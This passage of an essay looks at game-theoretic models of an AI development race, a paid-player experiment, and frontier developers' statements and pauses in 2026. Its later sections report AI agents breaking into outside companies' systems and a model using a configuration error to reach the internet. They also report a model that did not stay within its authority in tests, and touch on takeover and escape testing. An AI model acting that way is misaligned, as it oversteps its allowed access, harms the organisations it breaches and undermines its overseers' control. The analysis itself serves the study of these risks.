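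Other economists have also found that players may race at an expected loss, without relying on cancellation alone. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely if AGI arrives. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firms only below a critical number of them, but they still race above that number.

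### Whether the rival would have stopped

Tan assumes that the rival is already going ahead. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lets both sides choose. Two countries decide at the same time whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to speed up by taking less care. One of them will build it either way, and the first gets a payoff of A while the second gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either speeds up, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the catastrophic risk.

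Take A as 100, B as 20, x as 25% and c as 30. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival keeps to the normal pace | Rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps to the normal pace | 60 | 10 |
| Country speeds up | 50 | 30 |

If the rival keeps to the normal pace, the country does best to do the same. In general this is so when

$$(0.5-x)(A-B) < c$$

The left side, 20 here, is what a country gains on average by speeding up alone. If c were below 20, the countries would face the prisoner's dilemma of the title, in which each speeds up whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If c is above 20, mutual restraint is stable, because neither side gains by breaking it.

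It is also stable for both sides to speed up. When the rival speeds up (the right-hand column), speeding up scores 20 points more than keeping the normal pace, whatever the value of c, because both entries include c. So c cancels out in Abraham and colleagues' model as it does in Tan's, but only when the rival speeds up.

Tan attributes the disagreement to timing, since Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before a race begins and Tan models a race already under way. The two models also differ on what restraint can achieve. Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI built at the normal pace carries no risk of catastrophe, so mutual restraint removes the danger. In Tan's model any launch is risky, and although safety improves with time, the comparison that triggers a launch treats safety as fixed. The loser also gets almost nothing in Tan's model, while Abraham and colleagues let the second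 country benefit from adopting the technology later.

A country will usually be unsure what its rival is going to do, which puts it somewhere between the two models. If q is the probability that the rival keeps to the normal pace, the payoffs in Abraham and colleagues' model imply that a country should do the same when

$$q > \frac{(0.5-x)(A-B)}{c}$$

The country must be at least two-thirds sure that its rival will slow down when c is 30, but only 20% sure when c is 100. A country that dreads catastrophe more needs less trust in its rival, but a country with no trust at all should speed up however much it dreads catastrophe. The joint slowdown that some AI companies have called for would work by raising q.

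Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. Each country can then threaten to speed up permanently if the other speeds up once. The threat works best if AGI is probably some way off and if countries earn more in the meantime when both hold back than when both rush. It is weakest when AGI seems close, because there may be no later rounds in which to carry it out. It also depends on each country being able to detect what the other is doing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

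People can misjudge how likely a rival is to hold back. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, although many American politicians and executives talk as if it were. They want the United States to avoid provoking such a race. If they are right about China, Tan's model doesn't yet describe the situation, but it could if each government came to treat the other's launch as certain.

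### An experiment with paid players

The models predict what rational players would do, and few researchers have tested the argument on people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran an online experiment that 340 participants completed. Each played a company in a race against one other participant. In every round, the two simultaneously chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them a step and a half and earned more points immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

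Only players who won or tied the race risked a "setback", which wiped out everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner in the 90% group who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han published two predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often if the maximum risk was 90% than if it was 60%. They also measured each player's attitude to risk by having them pick one of six gambles, and expected this to predict who would choose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and those who had picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to do so. The study was too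 small to rule out a slight difference between the groups.

The researchers added the 10% group after the first results surprised them. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This is weak evidence that people respond to their own exposure. The difference is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant in the analysis that accounts for players' backgrounds and partners' influence on each other. The group also played later than the others, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups.

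The rules may explain part of this. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who does the same ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins and earns 110.4 points. In the 90% group, which faced the highest level of risk, that player has a 10% chance of losing those points, so the average is about 99. Even in that group, a sensible player had little reason to avoid Unsafe altogether.

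Fernández Domingos and Han then looked through the data for other patterns, a kind of exploratory analysis that is more likely to turn up results due to chance. The clearest pattern was that, across the whole sample, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were a little over twice as high if the opponent had just done so. In the regression they had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others, the odds were only about a third higher, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

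The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. This result is barely significant when the analysis controls for each player's first move, and not significant when it doesn't. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. Having a competitor may well have made people reckless, but the experiment can't show this because nobody played without one.

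The players' exposure was also much milder than in the models. They risked a few pounds, most of it a prize they had not yet won. The risk was private, because a player who chose Safe in every round could not suffer a setback, whatever the opponent did, just as Slotin would have been safe if he had put down the screwdriver. The danger therefore did not cancel out when a player compared Safe with Unsafe, yet players still chose Unsafe more than half the time. But caution meant giving up a small prize, and carelessness did not put their lives at risk, so the result is weak evidence about how the same people would behave if a rival's unsafe choice could kill them.

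### Making the winner pay or share

If L cancels because both players bear it, one remedy is a cost that only the launcher bears. Tan proposes requiring developers to deposit a large sum in advance and forfeit it if they launch without an independent safety certificate. Liability due after the catastrophe would be useless because nobody would be left to collect it.

In Tan's formula, the launcher pays only if the system fails. With the earlier figures, a liability of 1,000 would stop a player from launching at an expected loss to itself. A liability of 2,000, twice what one player would lose in a catastrophe, would make it count the rival's loss too. Tan admits that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin. But under the proposal as Tan describes it, an uncertified launcher loses the deposit whether or not the system fails. A certain loss of 400 deters a risk-neutral player as much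 as a 20% chance of losing 2,000, so the deposit could be a fifth of the size. It would still be enormous, and it would need to be larger to cover everyone outside the race, whom Tan's calculation leaves out.

A smaller deposit would shrink the suicide region but not eliminate it. Tan warns that a player who expected total dominance might think it worth losing the deposit. Penalties may also matter less to people than the formula implies, judging by the players who ignored the difference between a 60% and a 90% maximum risk.

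The other remedy is to make losing less bad. In Tan's model, players who were sure of getting half the prize whoever won would have no reason to try to be first. With the same figures, the loser's share must reach about 49% before players wait as long as would be best for both of them. A small share would do very little in a contest this lopsided. A 10% share raises the prize at which they launch only from 12.5 to about 15.6.

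In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add prize-sharing to Armstrong and colleagues' model and get a more encouraging result. Under a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, developers promise to give much of any extremely large profit from AI to good causes. A team that loses the race still gets something it values, which lowers its enmity.

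Suppose five teams with an enmity of 1 don't know anyone's capability, μ is 2, and each team values a dollar given to good causes 60% as much as a dollar it keeps. Without a clause, the risk of disaster is 60% and each team's expected payoff is 0.08. If all five pledge about 71% of the prize, they choose full safety and the payoff rises to about 0.49. Bova and colleagues find that teams gain most from joining when the competition is most dangerous. In their version, the clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed, so no team risks being the only one to give up its winnings.

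The promise's main weakness is that it may be hard to enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised that a company that had won the race might be powerful enough to ignore the promise or disrupt legal proceedings. Bova and colleagues show that teams would seldom want to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities, but the winner would be tempted to break the promise later, once the money had arrived. Tan's deposit avoids that problem because someone else already holds the money.

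All of these arrangements require outsiders to see what developers are doing, and Tan thinks better monitoring would help early in a race but could hurt near the end. A leader that knows its rival is years behind can take its time. A trailing developer that learns the leader is about to launch may rush out an unsafe system first. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they can see how close the others are. Inspectors could reduce this danger by reporting whether each developer is keeping to the agreed safety tests, which is what the countries Abraham and colleagues describe need to know, without revealing how near each one is to finishing.

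## What AI developers say about the danger to themselves, and what they have done

The players in that experiment risked a few pounds, and the models of a race assume that each side knows a launch could kill it. We can compare those assumptions with what frontier developers have said and done. Many have said publicly that their own work could kill everyone, including themselves, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed some of that work.

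### Who has said what

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That June, while he was co-founding the company, he said AI would probably end the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* traces how his tone changed after that, and by November 2023 he was saying he did not think people would go extinct.

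In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no probability, but several people in the field have given their own estimates. The first two figures in the table come from *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the next two from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

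| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10% to 25% | A catastrophe on the scale of human civilization |
| Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 | 10% to 20% | Human extinction |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Up to 20% | Human extinction |
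| Evan Hubinger, a research lead at Anthropic | Over 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |

Hubinger gave his figure in September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press "express fear privately". Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), said Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads work there on supervising very capable systems, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. The three posts appear in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

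If Marks is right, leaders' ignorance of the danger cannot explain why the work continues. But he was giving his impression, and no published survey confirms it.

Most of these figures are only a rough guide to personal exposure. Amodei's range covers catastrophes that he might survive. If half of them would kill him, his risk of dying in one would be between 5% and 12.5%. In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is even vaguer.

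Musk is unusual among AI developers in having talked about himself. In June 2025 he said he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to make Terminator real. He then decided that the technology would be developed with or without him, and that he would rather take part than watch. He thought the result would probably be good, but said that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

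By his own account, fear slowed him for as long as he thought slowing down would help. Once he decided it would not, he was in the position of a developer whose rival will launch anyway. He also wanted to build robots, so the conclusion suited him.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many people doubt that the speakers mean it. They accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful, raise their valuations, or invite regulation that would favor the largest firms. The argument began among critics on the left, and Ted Cruz and JD Vance have since made versions of it. When Hubinger's post spread, Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, and people took the post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests a different commercial motive for calls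 to slow down, because spending billions on a race may not be the best sales pitch.

In late 2024, Obsolete reviewed statements by the heads of the biggest technology companies and found that they mostly played down the danger from AI. If talk of extinction sold products, one would expect them to do the reverse. Mark Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos had called it overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had compared AI to a microwave oven. According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do harm. Altman and Amodei also became more optimistic in public as their companies grew.

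This is good evidence that an established company has little to gain from frightening people, but weaker evidence about a start-up that needs money and staff from people who already fear AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and want all work on superintelligence to stop, accept part of the charge. They suspect that in 2015 a talented executive could raise tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a threat to the world.

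They still think the marketing charge misses the point. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the same website, they point out that researchers with no company to promote, including them, gave these warnings years earlier, and that an executive's motives tell us little about how a superintelligent machine would behave. They are right about that, but motives matter a great deal to whether exposure makes people careful. An executive who does not believe his own warnings does not think he is in danger, so his behavior cannot show how people act when they think they are.

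The best evidence of sincerity is what people say in private. Axios reporters talked to dozens of people inside these companies for months and found them increasingly frightened. An employee at one of the companies told Obsolete that he had discussed the subject privately with nearly everyone who mattered, and that their concern was usually genuine. If the warnings were only marketing, people would sound more alarmed in public than in private, but Coxon described people who were more alarmed in private. All of this is testimony from insiders, though Coxon gave up his job to offer his.

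Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills requiring outside audits. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him alongside OpenAI's answer that it was working on safeguards no government yet required. Such lobbying is a reason to doubt that a company wants regulation, but it is weaker evidence about whether its staff are afraid, since a frightened developer may also oppose a rule that slows it down but not its rivals.

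### Why people build what they fear

In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask why anyone would build something that would kill the builder. Inventors have often died from their own work. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded, and his apprentice then developed better precautions. Most such inventors thought their work was safer than it was, but the heads of several AI companies have said that the danger is large, so their behavior needs another explanation.

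A cynic would say AI developers are following their incentives. An OpenAI researcher might think that the company will destroy the world whether or not she works there, and that Google would do it if OpenAI closed. If she stays, she gets a six- or seven-figure salary in the meantime.

This is the cancellation result applied to one employee. If her work adds one chance in 100,000 to the risk of extinction, and she values her own life at \$10 million, her own expected loss from staying is \$100. The expected loss among the world's eight billion people is 80,000 lives. Yudkowsky and Soares think people often overrate this explanation, although they quote Musk as a partial example of it.

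They put more weight on habit. AI researchers casually trade estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of a catastrophe as bad as extinction. A former head of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence put his between 10% and 90%. Engineers generally design a bridge so that its chance of serious structural failure over fifty years is below one in 100,000, a ten-thousandth of the low end of Amodei's range.

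Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to anesthesia. From the 1950s, between one and ten patients in every 10,000 died of it, and the rate hardly changed for more than two decades because anesthetists thought it low by the standards of surgery. A simple set of monitoring rules later cut it about a hundredfold. The comparison shows how a profession can get used to a high death rate, but not that people get used to a risk of their own death in the same way, since only the patients were at risk. The physicists who watched Slotin's screwdriver are a closer parallel because they were in danger themselves.

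Optimism is another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation, since people who overrate their chances are more likely to become founders. They imagine a contractor building his first bridge who dismisses engineers' letters about specific faults and puts the chance of any trouble at 20% at most. They think people give such a number only because they cannot deny the risk and don't want to alarm anyone.

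Amodei's more recent writing gives this some support. In a second essay on slowing down, published on 30 November 2026, he wrote that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and that the right choices can make those risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to think so, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier systems to set a good example.

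A developer can believe both that AI in general carries a 25% risk and that AI built by careful people carries hardly any. Anyone who believes this and considers themselves careful has a reason to launch before somebody careless does, as with the two rivals who each trusted their own system more.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some people believe in the danger without feeling it. They see the line about great companies as an example of what the economist Bryan Caplan calls a "missing mood", when someone describes a horror without the grief or alarm that should go with it. They doubt that anyone could say the line while picturing their friends dead.

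This is a guess about what other people were thinking, but Altman later said something that fits it. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, he said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also distinguished knowing about a danger from taking it in, writing that racing at all costs seems absurd "once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes".

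Yudkowsky and Soares's last explanation is selection. They say that some people in 2015 thought aligning a superintelligence might be as difficult as launching a rocket, and none of them founded OpenAI. They also say they talked to many of the founders beforehand and advised them against starting the company. On this account, the heads of AI companies are those who managed to convince themselves it would be fine. They note that engineers now often say China would otherwise build superintelligence first, a reason nobody gave when OpenAI began.

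Selection surely happened to some extent, since people who expect a project to kill them seldom start it. But the claim is hard to test as stated, because it measures how well people understood the danger partly by whether they started a company. A founder who understood the danger perfectly and went ahead for some other reason would look the same as one who didn't understand it.

### Shelters, successors and cures

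All of this supposes that developers would lose everything in a catastrophe. Some may expect to lose less.

The best-known shelter plan is that of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who told his team in 2023 that they would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing AGI. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025), which draws on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reports that he wanted the bunker because governments would want the technology so badly that its inventors would need protection, not as a way to survive the end of the world. He added that getting into the bunker would be optional.

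A bunker of this kind would protect researchers from other people but do little against a hostile superintelligence, and Sutskever does not seem to have suggested otherwise. It is therefore poor evidence that developers expect to escape extinction. It would still create some moral hazard, because it would give them some protection from a war over AI that everyone else would face unprotected.

Other people think being replaced by AI would not be much of a loss. In an argument with Musk, Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called him a "specieist" for favoring humans over future digital life. Obsolete cites several sources for Page's view that efforts to prevent extinction are "sentimental nonsense". These are second-hand accounts of private conversations. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), has publicly asked whether it would be so bad if AI took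 over and killed everyone.

Someone who holds this view would die with everyone else but believes they have much less to lose, and so will accept a much larger risk, like the ruler who keeps most of his comforts after a defeat. Yudkowsky and Soares think few developers hold this view. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that a milder idea has spread among some of Anthropic's staff, who expect humanity to safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei has rejected the idea and disputed the reporting. People would presumably survive such a handover, so expecting one does not mean accepting extinction.

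Illness gives developers a reason to hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Anyone who wants to live to see those cures has a selfish motive to take risks, as Bostrom's calculation showed.

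Yet Amodei argues for slowing down in the same essay where he tells these stories. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Under Bostrom's simplest assumptions, the average person has about a 5% chance of dying during a two-year wait, and the wait is worthwhile if it cuts a 25% risk to below about 21%. A selfish person and an altruist could therefore both agree with Amodei, so his proposal does not show whether he is worried about his own life or other people's.

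### What the companies did in 2026

In February, Semafor reported, under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

At about the same time, Anthropic was holding back a new model, Mythos, which could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. Amodei later wrote that the delay, from February to June, had probably erased a large part of Anthropic's lead of several months. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way of pausing.

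In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international system for slowing AI development. They said competition was too intense for any one company to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people had to coordinate "to survive". Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. That month OpenAI disclosed the break-in by its agents and paused part of its own development.

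Amodei's first essay followed in September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he thought a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage if it behaved as OpenAI's had. He proposed that every frontier developer admit outside inspectors with roughly the access of an employee, that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments try to bring in the rest of the world. Anthropic committed to admitting inspectors whatever its rivals did.

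OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause, its second in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its systems, repaired the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October. Late in September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authority in tests. By late November, OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

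On 30 November, in his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. He wanted time to guard the model against theft and improve its alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his statement that no security incident, or suspicion of one, prompted the delay.

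Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new model that "advances the frontier" for research on making later models more capable. He said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety work and more than 100 others are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continue.

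Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they also said that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals kept to similar standards, and that the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

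### What came before each pause

| When | What the company held back | What had happened first |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic's release of Mythos | The model had found serious security flaws |
| July onward | Part of OpenAI's training | Its agents had broken into outside companies |
| 20 September | Training of OpenAI's most capable models | A model had reached the internet without permission |
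| Late September | OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had exceeded its authority in tests |
| November to January | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | No incident, according to Amodei |

If fear of extinction were enough to produce restraint, people who had voiced that fear for years should have acted on it earlier. Altman gave his warning in 2015, but OpenAI's pauses came only in 2026, when its own agents did something alarming. The pauses ended once the company had dealt with that particular fault. Early in September, Pachocki had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer. Those problems were still unsolved on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed training with better safeguards.

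An incident can also make people believe more strongly in a danger, or feel it for the first time, as Altman's comment suggests. Similarly, Khrushchev took a remote risk in May 1962 and backed away from it in October. So OpenAI's record does not rule out that personal fear played a part, but it suggests that fear had little effect until something had gone visibly wrong.

Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence that people who share a danger take care. No incident at the company had prompted it, and Amodei wrote that six weeks was very substantial when American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. But in his September essay he had already given the break-in by OpenAI's agents as one of two reasons to slow down, and had written that every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them. His estimate of the risk of catastrophe was about the same in 2025 as in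 2023, so a higher estimate does not seem to explain why he acted in 2026.

He gave a different reason for the timing. He thought a pause in 2023 made little sense because the AI models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling powerful ones, and he compared the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, fear makes people hold back only once holding back can reduce the danger. That agrees with the models of a race, but someone who had preferred not to stop would give the same reason.

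Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research would continue. He bases this on a model built by his group, the AI Futures Project. The 14-day wait would matter more, postponing full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. These estimates depend on the group's assumptions, and they measure only lost time, not the improvements in security and alignment that Amodei wanted.

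Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts Anthropic's motive for delaying pretraining. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days before the essay, and only Anthropic knows when pretraining would have begun without the delay or when it will begin now. In its October prospectus, it had already told investors about the delay, describing it as a step to protect the model from theft and one of several that might cost it revenue. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, although index funds also had to buy them at the time. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) carried a claim on 5 November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, and on 9 November Anthropic released new versions of two products.

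Even the skeptical writer believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus is better evidence than the essay that the delay is real, but neither can show whether Anthropic delayed out of fear, caution about theft or concern for its reputation.

The law explains little of this. In November Amodei was still asking for legislation that would let the government block dangerous releases and training runs. The administration had shown no interest in a pause. In September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause", arguing that the Chinese wouldn't.

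Models of a race fit the size of these pauses fairly well. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leading team that can see its rivals takes only as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic said in February that it would pause only with a significant lead. It used part of its lead to pause on Mythos for six weeks, which is about half of a three-month lead. The employees who signed the July petition said that nobody could stop alone. But OpenAI did stop for 11 days while its rivals went on, at what it called "a real competitive cost". A developer that was certain its rivals' systems were as dangerous as its own would have had no reason to stop for its own safety.

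The view that personal danger makes people gamble fits AI developers least well, because Altman and Amodei can stop safely, as Coxon did, while a ruler who fears a coup cannot. But if they stopped, they might lose their chance to shape what happens, which is a strong motive for going ahead.

### Who left and who stayed

The people who say they are most worried have responded in different ways. Coxon resigned and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger and Marks, who both work on safety, kept their jobs. In September Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee while warning that most people could die if anyone built superintelligence without more robust alignment. Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, another company that aims to build superintelligence. Musk started an AI company after warning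 that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

Coxon and Hubinger are the most useful pair to compare, because they worked at the same company and said much the same about the danger. Coxon thought the company was behaving irresponsibly, whereas Hubinger thought it was trying its best, though not clearly on track. Their decisions about whether to leave therefore seem to have depended less on how afraid they were than on how they thought working there affected the risk.

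Departures can also make a company less inclined to stop development, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 employees are deeply worried, and that 10% of them leave each year, compared with 2% of the others. Without any hiring, the share who are worried would fall from 40% to about 30% in five years.

Hiring can work the other way. Amodei wrote in his second essay that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Marks's remark about senior staff suggests that worried people can reach senior positions. Together, these pressures would probably favor people who think AI is very dangerous but that it is better for them to be building it, and such people could remain frightened for years without slowing down.

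### What would tell the views apart

The legislators' votes were informative because some had sons of draft age and others had daughters. Extinction allows no such comparison, since it would kill a company's cautious and reckless employees alike. Researchers would have to look for smaller differences, for example by comparing developers who have young children with colleagues of the same age who don't, to see which of them signed the petition, moved to safety work or resigned. Parents may differ from other people in many ways, so this would be weaker evidence than the draft study.

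Surveys would be more useful if researchers asked each developer, in confidence, how likely catastrophe is if their company goes ahead and how likely it is if the company stops. If sharing a danger makes people careful, those who see the biggest gap between the two probabilities should push hardest for restraint. Someone caught in a race would give two high, nearly equal probabilities. If people with a wide gap behaved no differently from the rest, exposure would appear to change little, and habit or a lack of feeling would better explain their behavior.

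Outsiders could also learn more from pauses if they could see them. A company that cared only about its reputation would have little reason to hold back in secret. The inspectors Anthropic has promised to admit could record when it delays something, what its staff believed at the time and whether anything had gone wrong beforehand. They could also report whether the company resumes when its staff think the danger has fallen or when a rival catches up.

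Anthropic faces a test of this kind in January 2027. Amodei has said that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but also that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He has not said how high the risk would have to be. Extending the delay would be the clearest sign yet that developers will hold back because of what they believe, if by then the company has had no new incident, its rivals are gaining on it and its own security and alignment work has fallen short. If it starts on time with that work unfinished, competition would be the more likely explanation.
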